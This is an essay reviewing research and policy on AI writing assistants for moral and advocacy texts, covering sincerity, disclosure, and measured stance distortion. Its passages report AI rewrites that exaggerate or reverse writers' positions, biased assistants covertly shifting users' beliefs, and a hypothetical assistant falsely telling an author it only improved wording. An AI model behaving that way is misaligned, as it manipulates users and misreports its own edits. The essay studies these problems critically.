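Well before chatbots, philosophers were debating the related question of whether people should accept moral claims on someone else's word, which is known as relying on moral testimony. If a reliable friend tells you that the last train leaves at eleven, you can simply believe it. But if that friend tells you that eating meat is wrong, and you believe it without knowing why it's wrong, something seems to be missing.

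In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argued that ordinary adults have strong reasons not to rely on moral testimony. Hills doesn't deny that testimony can pass on knowledge. According to Jones and Schroeter (2014), who disagree with Hills, both sides accept that a person can even learn the reasons for a moral claim this way. But Hills thinks one person can't pass moral understanding on to another. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes Hills's version of moral understanding as a set of abilities: giving moral explanations, following other people's, and drawing moral conclusions. Hearing a correct explanation doesn't give someone these abilities.

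*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains why this might matter. On a Kantian view, people should do the right thing because it is their duty, and someone who merely follows instructions isn't doing that. Understanding the reasons makes it possible to act from duty. Hills's later survey of the debate, *Moral Testimony* (2013), also discusses the possibility that relying on testimony damages a person's character.

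Defenders of moral testimony reply in several ways. Jones and Schroeter argue that someone who learns a moral reason from another person can act for that reason. They add that people who deliberate together sometimes have to defer to one another, and that trusting one's own judgement too much can derail the discussion. Philosophy Etc's *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives us knowledge at best, not understanding, but argues that this makes it less than ideal rather than bad, and that ignoring a reliable adviser doesn't give anyone more understanding. Sliwa argues that Hills's account of moral understanding is too narrow, and that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong.

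The woman writing about the death penalty could appeal to either side. On Sliwa's account, she may fully understand that execution is wrong even if she argues clumsily, whereas on Hills's account, understanding requires that she be able to explain why it is wrong. Her original letter already depended partly on testimony, since her faith taught her that nobody is beyond mercy. If borrowing a moral view made a signature insincere, her signature on that letter would be insincere too.

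### Is it enough to endorse the draft?

An assistant that drafts an argument gives reasons as well as a conclusion, and the writer can check those reasons. She may recognise a good argument that she could never have produced, as philosophy students often do, and repeating it is not insincere.

The abilities Hills describes are a reasonable test of whether the letter writer has made the argument her own. Suppose the draft says that capital punishment is unequal because juries impose it more often when the victim is white. She should be able to explain why that would be unjust, and say whether the same argument counts against long prison sentences and whether she would accept executions if courts removed the inequality. If she would still oppose all executions, inequality can't be her whole reason, and she may want to put mercy back into the letter.

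So endorsing a text after reflection seems to be enough for sincerity, but people often endorse AI text with much less thought. Writers in the autocomplete interviews accepted sentences because they "weren't wrong", and those in the UK study left most AI paragraphs unedited. Agreeing with each sentence doesn't show that a writer can defend the argument or that it is the one she cares about. Writing with AI can also be part of the reason she later endorses the text, since biased assistants shifted people's beliefs as well as their texts. A persuasive book can also change beliefs, but the reader usually knows where the idea came from.

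Even when people fully endorse what AI wrote for them, readers may learn less from their signature than they used to. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that when a human expert writes a text, this is itself evidence that its view is worth thinking about. Readers can't evaluate every argument fully, so they use the author's effort and judgement as a guide. In *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* (2025), Srivastava worries more generally that separating words from human thought weakens accountability and hides what people intend.

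*Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (Schuklenk, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that editors should judge the work and that whoever submits it should answer for it as its named guarantor, regardless of who composed it. *Publishing Robots* (Eva, Hadsell and Huitt) proposes that journals consider AI-written philosophy if at least one human sponsors it, which would let someone answer for an argument without pretending to have written it.

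A proof or a philosophical argument may need only a guarantor, because readers can test it for themselves. Readers of a letter to a newspaper also learn what a fellow citizen thinks and how much she cares. If they don't know who wrote the letter, they can still judge its argument about deterrence, but they can't learn that someone in their town believes in mercy.

### Signing text that doesn't feel like one's own

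Draxler and colleagues tested whether people put their names to text they don't feel they wrote. They asked 30 people to produce postcards about a trip to New York in four ways: writing alone, editing a GPT-3 text, choosing between several GPT-3 texts, or simply receiving one. The participants then uploaded the postcards to a blog, filled in the author field and said whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

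For all three kinds of AI postcard, people mostly said that the text belonged to the AI. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI in the author field. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Seventeen participants thought marking AI-assisted texts shouldn't be mandatory. One called AI "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", while another worried that friends would take offence at a lack of effort.

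These were postcards, so little depended on them, and some people may have read "author" as a request for their own name. A second study, with 96 people, suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to AI. Participants were more willing to say that a text belonged to a ghostwriter if they thought the ghostwriter was human, and the gap between who they said owned the text and whom they named as author was even larger.

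People feel more ownership when they do more of the work. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that two kinds of AI help lowered average ownership ratings by 1.03 and 0.85 points, while personalizing the help raised them by 0.43. Personalization had no detectable effect in the postcard study, but it was a small study.

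A feeling of ownership is a poor guide to whether a text expresses its author's position. If an assistant imitates a writer's style, a letter could feel like hers even though the assistant changed its main reason from mercy to deterrence. Another writer might feel little ownership of a plain grammatical rewrite that preserves every claim. Developers who design assistants to increase this feeling could therefore make writers more comfortable signing views they don't hold.

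### Less credit, but not less blame

Other people also divide up responsibility for AI-assisted text, and they do so unevenly. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) gave 1,802 people in four countries a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had written the post without AI, generated it with a standard chatbot, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post was either useful to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

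The table gives the change in ratings when Robin used a standard chatbot instead of writing without AI. A programming error spoiled the no-AI comparison in Singapore.

| Country | Credit for the useful post | Blame for the harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (could be chance) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (could be chance) |

Using the personalized model restored most of Robin's lost credit in Britain and the United States, perhaps because Robin's earlier work had been used to build it. The personalized model did not reliably reduce blame anywhere.

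This seems a fair way to treat someone who skims a post and publishes it. Robin did less to earn the credit, but a person can deserve blame just for being careless. Participants might have judged Robin differently if Robin had checked the text carefully. The post also contained information, whereas a moral letter can offend people without saying anything false.

Readers draw conclusions about an author's character as well. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, showed people a message from a friend who either apologised or blamed them for a failed event. Some of the messages carried a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of them. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write like this (W) and how likely a cold person would be (C). The researchers then calculated

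V = W / (W + C).

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence about whether its sender is warm or cold. Ratings of 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one would give 0.8, which is strong evidence of warmth. The label made apologies weaker evidence of warmth and blaming messages weaker evidence of coldness.

An author who admits to using AI may therefore seem less compassionate in a plea for mercy and less harsh in a demand for punishment. This is consistent with the results about Robin, because people can be less sure what a text reveals about its author and still hold the author responsible for its effects.

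### What the rules require

Publication-ethics bodies agree that humans are responsible for what they write with AI. *Authorship and AI tools*, a position statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), bars AI from authorship because it can't take responsibility for the work, and requires authors to disclose its use. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026, holds humans responsible for any material they produce with AI. Its *Use of AI by Authors* tells journals to require disclosure at submission and warns that hiding AI use may count as misconduct.

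Good citations matter in ethics too. Prindle Institute (2026), discussing unreliable AI-assisted work in medical ethics, warns that moral language can "launder factual unreliability".

Philosophy journals have had to decide whether an argument can be an author's own if AI suggested it. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reproduces the rules of *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy. Under these rules, authors must take responsibility for their assertions, arguments and sources. The journal treats presenting sentences or objections generated by an AI tool as one's own as plagiarism. Authors must disclose such material and may need to find the person who first had the idea.

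In 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Goldstein, in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, describes supplying the thesis, developing some of the arguments, correcting errors and approving the drafts. Goldstein could presumably defend the article as well as most authors could, and nobody hid the AI's role. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal nevertheless banned AI-authored content soon afterwards, so it evidently did not consider an accountable human and full disclosure enough.

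Newspapers and magazines vary more. Education Week's *Opinion Submission Guidelines* tell contributors not to use generative AI for writing or research unless they disclose it to the editors beforehand. The Yale Review's *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires work to reflect "the discernment and intent of a human author" and asks writers to explain any prominent AI material. The Washington Post has guest writers confirm that AI or editing software did not create or "manipulate" their submissions, which, read literally, would rule out using a spellchecker.

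One of the Post's guest columns, by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, shows how hard such a rule is to apply. A detector labelled it entirely AI-written. In a statement quoted by Semafor, Schnell wrote that the essay came from his own thinking and that ChatGPT had refined a few arguments and checked the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. If his account is right, the detector exaggerated the AI's part, but "refining a few arguments" could still mean anything from shortening a sentence to replacing a reason.

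### What happens when authors disclose

Disclosing AI use usually lowers people's trust in the person who discloses it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants that found this effect, even among people who already suspected AI use. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes another study in which readers trusted the text as much as before but thought its creator was less qualified and less hard-working.

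How much authors disclose about their use of AI may affect readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed version lowered trust, although about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it. It also told readers where to report errors, which may have made errors seem likely. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line version.

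Labeling a message as AI-generated has much less effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policy moved readers' opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw an AI or human label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found the same in conversations, where support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 with one. The study ruled out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence.

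Older results are less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Ratings of persuasiveness can differ from changes in opinion, however, because people may say an argument is weak and still be moved by it.

Authors therefore have little incentive to be honest about AI help. Disclosure probably lowers readers' trust in them without making readers more careful about the argument, while in the UK study, undisclosed AI text increased trust in writers. When only some writers disclose, those who don't may even benefit. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that when only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible. If three of ten letters disclose AI help, readers may assume the other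 seven were written without it.

Leiter Reports' *a public choice analysis of the new ai policy* (2026) raises a related worry that disclosure may be unfair to unknown authors. Disclosure relies on honesty, and readers who distrust AI may give well-known scholars the benefit of the doubt, while an unknown author who says "I wrote this myself" has less to back up the claim.

### Should authors disclose mere editing?

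The case for disclosing AI editing is that it can change a moral claim. One philosopher commenting on the *Ethics* policy pointed out that different words, or the same words in a different order, can mean different things. The grammar edit that reversed a student's point about self-driving cars is an extreme example. In Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, the journal's editor, Douglas Portmore, suggested acknowledging AI editing as one would thank a copyeditor.

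Portmore later softened this position, telling readers who asked about the final policy that using ChatGPT to improve a sentence, even without acknowledgement, did not seem dishonest, because the author takes credit for the ideas. A non-native English speaker welcomed this, explaining that the author still decided whether to accept each correction. If every disclosure made readers trust an author less, the people who most need such help would be harmed the most.

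Readers might not learn much from universal disclosure, either. Editors whom the Open Library of Humanities consulted said that AI tools are now so common that declaring every use would be unrealistic. If nearly every article carried the same notice, readers couldn't tell whether an author had used AI to correct a comma or to supply an argument. The publisher John Benjamins already has a separate category of AI uses that authors need not disclose.

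*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for research articles. Authors would disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise has a substantive influence on the work. Using AI to correct spelling and grammar or polish the text would generally be exempt, but many small uses could together require disclosure. The draft acknowledges that philosophers may regard language editing as substantive. It was open for consultation until October 2026.

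A threshold based on meaning makes more sense for moral writing than one based on the number of AI words. Changing "never" to "reconsider" affects only one word but deserves more attention than correcting fifty commas. But authors would have to recognise when an assistant has influenced their judgement, and the autocomplete experiments suggest that they often don't. They can more reliably report how they used the assistant: "I wrote a draft and asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar", or "ChatGPT suggested the argument about deterrence". Readers would then know where to look for changes the author may have missed.

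## What reduces unwanted changes?

Telling readers how AI helped with a letter doesn't reverse the changes it made to the argument. Writers can try to prevent unwanted changes by working differently, and companies can redesign their assistants or the models behind them. So far, changing how writers work looks like the better option, because warnings have mostly failed and the one change to a model that clearly worked made people like its text less.

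### Drafting before asking for help

Writers who work out what they think before opening an AI assistant can compare its text with their own view, and they may borrow fewer of its ideas. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people a claim about health, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses, and asked for as many supporting ideas as possible. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the rest first had to write down at least three ideas of their own.

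People who began alone wrote ideas that shared less wording with the AI's, with an overlap score of 0.648 compared with 0.899 in the other group. They also felt more like the authors of their ideas (5.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). Some of the lower overlap comes from the design, because they wrote their first three ideas before using the AI and couldn't have copied them from it, but drafting first is meant to prevent copying in this way. The researchers chose the claim that participants defended, so the experiment can't show whether drafting first protects someone's own moral position.

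A person's early ideas can survive a lot of later AI work, at least in fiction. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. When a person planned the stories and AI did everything else, the stories were more varied than those AI produced alone, and stayed more varied through both revisions. Judges found them about as creative as the AI-only stories. A person who wrote the first draft from an AI plan, or who only reviewed the story, added much less variety.

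Starting from an AI draft and fixing it afterwards seems to work less well. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people planned texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, then wrote some alone and edited AI drafts of the others. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the results were still closer to the AI's style than to the person's unaided writing. Participants thought the edited texts represented them just as well as the ones they wrote alone. The study measured style, not claims, but someone who doesn't notice that a letter still sounds like AI might also miss a change to the reasons it gives.

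Drafting first isn't enough to prevent unwanted changes if the writer then adopts the AI's version. In the UK study of political paragraphs, everyone wrote their own paragraph before seeing the AI's, and the AI versions still changed how readers saw the writers.

### Asking for criticism or information

Writers can also keep the assistant's sentences out of their text. In the study of essays on money and happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who used the assistant mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar in content to those written without one. The two groups also gave similar ratings for creativity and voice. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the study suggests this practice may work but doesn't test it.

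Some assistants are designed to leave the wording to the writer. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that asks students about weak points in their arguments and is instructed never to supply wording. In an exploratory study, 65 secondary-school students used either this chatbot or an ordinary educational one that ran on the same model. Ideas were the subject of 56% of the dialogue with the questioning chatbot, compared with 44% with the ordinary one. The study covered how students revised and how good their essays were, but not whether their positions stayed closer to what they believed.

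An assistant can also influence a writer's argument through criticism, without writing any of the text. If it always asks about deterrence, many letters will end up mentioning deterrence. More revision doesn't guarantee a better text, either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), writers added about 15 words after feedback from an AI designed to be objective and 7 to 9 after feedback from flattering ones, but the study detected no difference in the quality of the final texts. A writer can reasonably ignore criticism that would change her argument in ways she doesn't want.

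### Checking a rewrite claim by claim

Someone who does want a rewrite can check it against notes she made beforehand. For a moral argument, the notes should record her position, her reasons and how sure she is. Suppose the woman who opposes the death penalty adds a third sentence to her draft:

"I don't think the state should ever execute anyone. Courts make mistakes, and my faith teaches that nobody is beyond mercy. I would rather pay to keep a murderer in prison for life than have him killed in my name."

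She asks an assistant to polish it and gets back:

"The state should not execute people while courts continue to make mistakes. Many faith traditions also recognize the importance of mercy. Life imprisonment is a more humane and cost-effective alternative."

The new version reads smoothly and is still on her side, but none of its sentences quite matches her notes.

| Her notes | The rewrite | What changed |
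|---|---|---|
| No executions, even when guilt is certain. I'm sure of this. | No executions "while courts continue to make mistakes" | Her rule now has a condition, and would allow executions if courts became reliable. |
| Nobody is beyond mercy. I believe this because of my faith. | Many faiths recognize the importance of mercy. | Her own reason has become a fact about religions. |
| I'd pay for life sentences so that the state doesn't kill in my name. | Life imprisonment is humane and cost-effective. | Her willingness to pay has become a claim about saving money, which she hasn't checked. |

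She needs to look for each of her notes in the rewrite to find what is missing, such as her sense of responsibility for what the state does in her name. She also needs to check each sentence of the rewrite against her notes to find what the assistant added, such as the point about cost. She may want to keep the change from "I don't think" to "should not", because she wrote in her notes that she is sure. She could then open with "The state should never execute anyone" and restore her other two sentences.

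Nobody has tested this exact check on moral writing, but part of it has good experimental support. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal, four of which had deliberate flaws, such as invented sources. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Students who gave reasons accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions than the other group (41% versus 65%) and just as many of the sound ones.

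Considering suggestions one at a time seemed to do little by itself. Among students who considered them this way without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight, about the same as the 32% who chose "accept all" in a third group that had that option. Only 16% of those who gave reasons accepted all eight. *TreeWriter* (2026) similarly reports that highlighting changes helped people compare versions of a document, but that many still accepted edits without looking closely.

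Many of the students' reasons were shallow, such as "it's reasonable". Also, the flaws were errors, whereas an assistant can replace a moral reason with a different one that is true. Someone checking a moral text therefore has to ask whether each sentence says what she meant, as well as whether it is right.

### Warnings, value charts and second opinions

None of the pop-up reminders that Röttger and colleagues tested reliably changed how often writers edited an AI paragraph or preferred it to their own. The test involved 669 new writers, who followed the same steps as in the main UK study, except that some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. One version said that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, another said that it tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, and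 a third mentioned all four effects. Without a pop-up, writers edited the AI paragraph in 23.1% of cases and preferred it to their own in 57.8%.

The researchers conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept changes they dislike. But the pop-ups told writers what AI tends to do, not what it had done to their own paragraphs, so a writer could believe the warning and still think her paragraph was fine. Showing writers how readers had rated each of their two versions would be more informative. The warnings that failed in the biased autocomplete experiment may have had the same weakness.

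Telling people about an assistant's values before they write has had somewhat better results. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, such as a description of a favourite festival or a request for leave, with suggestions from GPT-4o. One group was told nothing about the AI's values. A second first saw charts of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. A third answered the questions themselves before seeing the charts, and a fourth saw their own answers next to the AI's.

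People who began with the charts took 23.8% of their text from the AI, about 35% less than the 36.4% taken by people who saw no charts. The average reduction across all three groups with charts was 20%, but the other two groups' results could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the side-by-side comparison to work best.

Even the successful version needs another test, because the analysis seems to have counted each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Most of the AI's suggestions were also neutral on the values in the charts, so the charts may just have encouraged people to write more themselves. That could still be useful, but people who use fewer of an assistant's words aren't necessarily less influenced by it. Biased autocomplete shifted the attitudes even of people who accepted no suggestions.

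A second assistant might offset the habits of the first. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* compared one general assistant with a specialised pair. For argumentative essays, one of the pair raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. Using one assistant made people's ideas slightly more alike, but with two assistants the similarity score (0.737) was almost the same as for people writing alone (0.735). The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and people using two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often.

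The pair always combined Claude with ChatGPT, so the study can't separate the effect of different roles from the effect of different models. It also compared writers with one another, not with their own views. An assistant assigned to raise counterarguments could keep a group's essays varied while making each author sound less committed.

### Choosing among several drafts

Röttger and colleagues also tried to change the AI's text to reduce its tendency to make opinions seem more extreme, which writers especially disliked. In this experiment, 769 writers each gave an assistant bullet points on three propositions. The assistant handled one proposition in the ordinary way, one with an extra instruction and one by choosing among several drafts. Then 2,543 readers rated the results.

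The extra instruction explained that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most of them dislike this, and told the model not to distort the writer's stance. AI drafts raised perceived extremity by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale without the instruction and by 6.2 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding "don't change my position" to a request may therefore not work.

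Choosing among drafts worked better. The researchers first trained two predictors on the reader ratings from their main study. Both estimate where readers would place a writer's stance, from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly in favour). One rates a finished paragraph. The other uses the writer's bullet points to estimate how readers would rate the paragraph that person would write alone. The program can then compare each draft's estimated rating with this baseline.

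The assistant then wrote ten drafts, and the program calculated for each one

δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|,

where s is the draft's predicted stance and t is the predicted stance of the writer's own words. Because 50 is neutral, a positive δ means that the draft seems more extreme than the writer would. The program multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if it was positive and by 0.448 otherwise, then chose the draft with the lowest score. The weights reflect how many writers objected to seeming more extreme and how many to seeming more moderate.

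Suppose t is 80 and three of the drafts have predicted stances of 92, 85 and 73. Their δ values are 12, 5 and −7, so their scores are about 8.3, 3.4 and 3.1. The program would choose the draft at 73 even though the one at 85 is closer to t, because the score penalizes exaggeration more than understatement.

The chosen drafts raised perceived extremity by only 3.4 points, a reported 54.6% reduction. The method is less reliable for any one writer than this average suggests, because the two predictors were off by about 6 and 9 points on average.

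The formula also measures only distance from neutral, so if t is 80, a draft at 20 gets a perfect score even though it argues just as strongly for the other side. This probably mattered little here, because the bullet points made each writer's side clear. But GPT-4 reversed some of the comments opposing same-sex marriage, and this formula might not have caught that. Comparing s directly with t would catch such reversals.

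### Why did confidence fall too?

Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 58.9% of cases with ordinary drafts, but only 48.8% when the program chose the draft. The chosen drafts had lost some of the qualities that writers like. AI's boost was 27.3% smaller for perceived confidence, 26.9% smaller for clarity and 16.7% smaller for how knowledgeable the writer seemed.

Readers tend to associate these qualities with extremity, and the more closely their ratings of a quality tracked their ratings of extremity, the more that quality fell. A draft that says higher taxes "may sometimes be justified" sounds both more moderate and less sure than one that calls them "essential". The program could only choose between whole drafts, so it couldn't select the moderate position without the hesitant tone.

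A statement can be confident without being extreme, though. "I am certain that courts should impose the death penalty less often" is confident and fairly moderate. A program that revised individual sentences, or scored confidence as well as stance, might keep more of what writers like. Some of the fall in preference may also have occurred because the assistant wrote the drafts in sets of five, which could have made each one weaker than a single ordinary draft. Researchers could check this by offering some writers a randomly chosen draft from the same sets.

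### Would companies offer a more faithful assistant?

Developers train assistants partly on what people prefer, so a change that lowers preference by ten percentage points is hard to justify commercially. Writers say they don't want to seem more extreme, but they like the confident, clear text that makes them seem that way. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to reduce these distortions unless someone finds a way to do it without lowering preference.

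That may be too pessimistic. The writers never saw how readers reacted to them, and a politician who will have to defend every sentence might value accuracy more. Writers still preferred the AI paragraph in nearly half the cases, so a company could offer the more faithful version as an option. But many people would probably leave it off, for the same reason they leave AI drafts unedited.

Better measures of faithfulness would help, because a company can't train a model to preserve people's claims, or advertise that it does, without some way to check. *PeerReveal* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare 1,810 AI-rewritten peer reviews with the originals. The model rated 91.2% of the rewrites as faithful and the reviewer's stance as unchanged in 99.4%. Most of the unfaithful rewrites had only dropped a detail, such as a citation. Models may therefore be quite good at preserving a position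 when the original states it plainly and gives reasons, as peer reviews usually do.

An AI judge could still miss changes that matter to the author, and other people can't always tell whether a claim has changed. Annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* agreed only weakly about which rewritten claims had changed (a kappa of 0.25). The author can best judge whether "should not" is closer to her view than "I don't think". A company could ask writers to confirm a short list of their claims, then train its model to produce the text people like best among the versions that preserve every claim on the list. The training would then no longer reward the model for making a draft more attractive by changing those claims.

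Personalization might also help, since an assistant could learn from an author's earlier letters that she argues from faith. The existing studies mostly measure how people feel about personalized text and how they work with it, and their results conflict. Imitating people's style increased their sense of ownership in *Who Owns the Text?*, while help based on passages they had highlighted reduced it in *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026). People who received the personalized help in the second study also made fewer edits, about 590 on average compared with about 1,850 for the others. They may have had less to correct, or they may have checked less carefully. An assistant that relies on old letters could also introduce an opinion the author no longer holds, and she might not notice because the style is familiar.

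## What do AI developers tell their assistants to do with advocacy and moral writing?

AI developers set rules for how their assistants should behave, and some publish them. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, dated January 21, 2026, are two of the most detailed. Both companies let their assistants argue one side of a moral question when a user asks, but they give different reasons for allowing it.

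### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October revision organises OpenAI's rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model, which OpenAI now calls GPT, should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It shouldn't adopt a perspective just because the user seems to want to hear it. Someone who asks whether assisted dying is wrong should therefore get a fair account of the arguments, even if her earlier messages show that she opposes it. GPT can write the case against it if she asks for that.

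OpenAI also gave this permission in an earlier version of its Model Spec. According to the rules listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI told the model to present views "from any point of an opinion spectrum". It also told the model not to help with "targeted manipulation of political views", but an op-ed for a newspaper's general readership is not obviously targeted at anyone.

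OpenAI ranks its rules, and users can explicitly override the ones at "user level". In that earlier version, these included the rules to take an objective point of view and not to lie. The assistant may therefore write a one-sided essay when a user asks for one, since the request overrides the default of objectivity.

Developers who build products on GPT can also ask it to argue from a particular perspective. A campaign group could offer its supporters a writing tool that always argues the group's side, much like the biased autocomplete in the earlier experiments.

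The new rules on human agency come closest to prohibiting GPT from changing a writer's position. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT can point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, GPT could ask the woman writing about the death penalty whether she really means "never", but it shouldn't change the word to "reconsider" because it expects her to change her mind.

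OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style so that GPT can adapt to each person's preferences. This could help writers keep their own voice, but the UK study found that the text people prefer can still misrepresent them. New guidance on memory and past conversations may also reduce the risk that an assistant will bring back an opinion the author has abandoned. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, GPT should use such context without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request.

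OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. The company is more reluctant to intervene on moral questions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends intellectual freedom and says OpenAI doesn't want to adjudicate morality. This distinction is hard to apply to op-eds, where many sentences mix factual and moral claims. For example, "Assisted dying abandons the vulnerable" is partly a prediction about who will use it and partly a judgement about what society owes them.

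Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Models also may not follow the published rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### When is an assistant speaking for itself?

Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution that relies more on character and judgement than OpenAI's document does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) holds Claude to a very high standard of honesty, which rules out even white lies. Persuasive writing would be hard to reconcile with that standard if every sentence Claude wrote counted as a statement of its own view.

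Claude's honesty standard applies only to sincere assertions, in which Claude itself tells someone that a claim is true. An essay that argues an assigned side contains performative assertions, which both Claude and the user understand are not a direct expression of Claude's views. If a user asks whether the death penalty deters crime, Claude must answer honestly, but it can write the strongest case for deterrence on request without lying, whatever its own answer would be.

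People make similar exceptions for one another. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz treats honesty as a nearly absolute rule but allows playing devil's advocate or another character.

The exception is narrower than it may look. If Claude invents a statistic for a persuasive essay, the user knows that Claude is arguing a side but probably assumes the statistic is real, so they don't both understand it as part of the performance. Claude's remarks about a text are also sincere assertions. If Claude changes "never" to "reconsider" in a letter and tells the user "I've only improved the wording", that message is false even if the letter itself is performative.

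The newspaper's readers don't know about the arrangement between Claude and the author, and they take the letter as her sincere view. The distinction settles whether Claude is lying to the author, but not whether she is being honest with her readers.

On contested questions such as the ethics of abortion, Askell and colleagues want Claude to behave somewhat like a judge or civil servant who serves people on all sides. By default, it should give balanced information, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer its own opinion. It should also be willing to make the best case for a view it doesn't hold, in terms the view's supporters would recognise. GPT-4's rewrite of the Indian participant's comment on same-sex marriage would clearly fail that standard. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome.

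Two other rules apply to editing. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, which suggests it shouldn't rewrite an argument when someone asked for better punctuation. And if it is unwilling to do all of a task, it should say so rather than hand over a weakened version while pretending to have done its best. An assistant that deliberately softened an argument it disliked without telling the author would break this second rule, but one that did so out of habit might not, because it wouldn't be pretending.

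The constitution also covers users' independent thinking. It expresses the hope that Claude will help people be "smarter and saner by their own lights", and it treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign of manipulation. It accepts that people will rely on Claude for some work, provided they would endorse that reliance on reflection. A busy charity director might endorse having Claude draft an appeal, but a student trying to work out what she thinks about euthanasia might not endorse having it write her essay, even if she enjoyed having the essay finished.

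### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google's guidance for its Gemini app also calls for a balanced account of several viewpoints on contested topics unless the user asks for something else. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. It reported that they refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for an earlier model.

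xAI has published the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 these told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. That instruction concerned what Grok said in its own answers, which is a separate matter from how it should edit someone else's.

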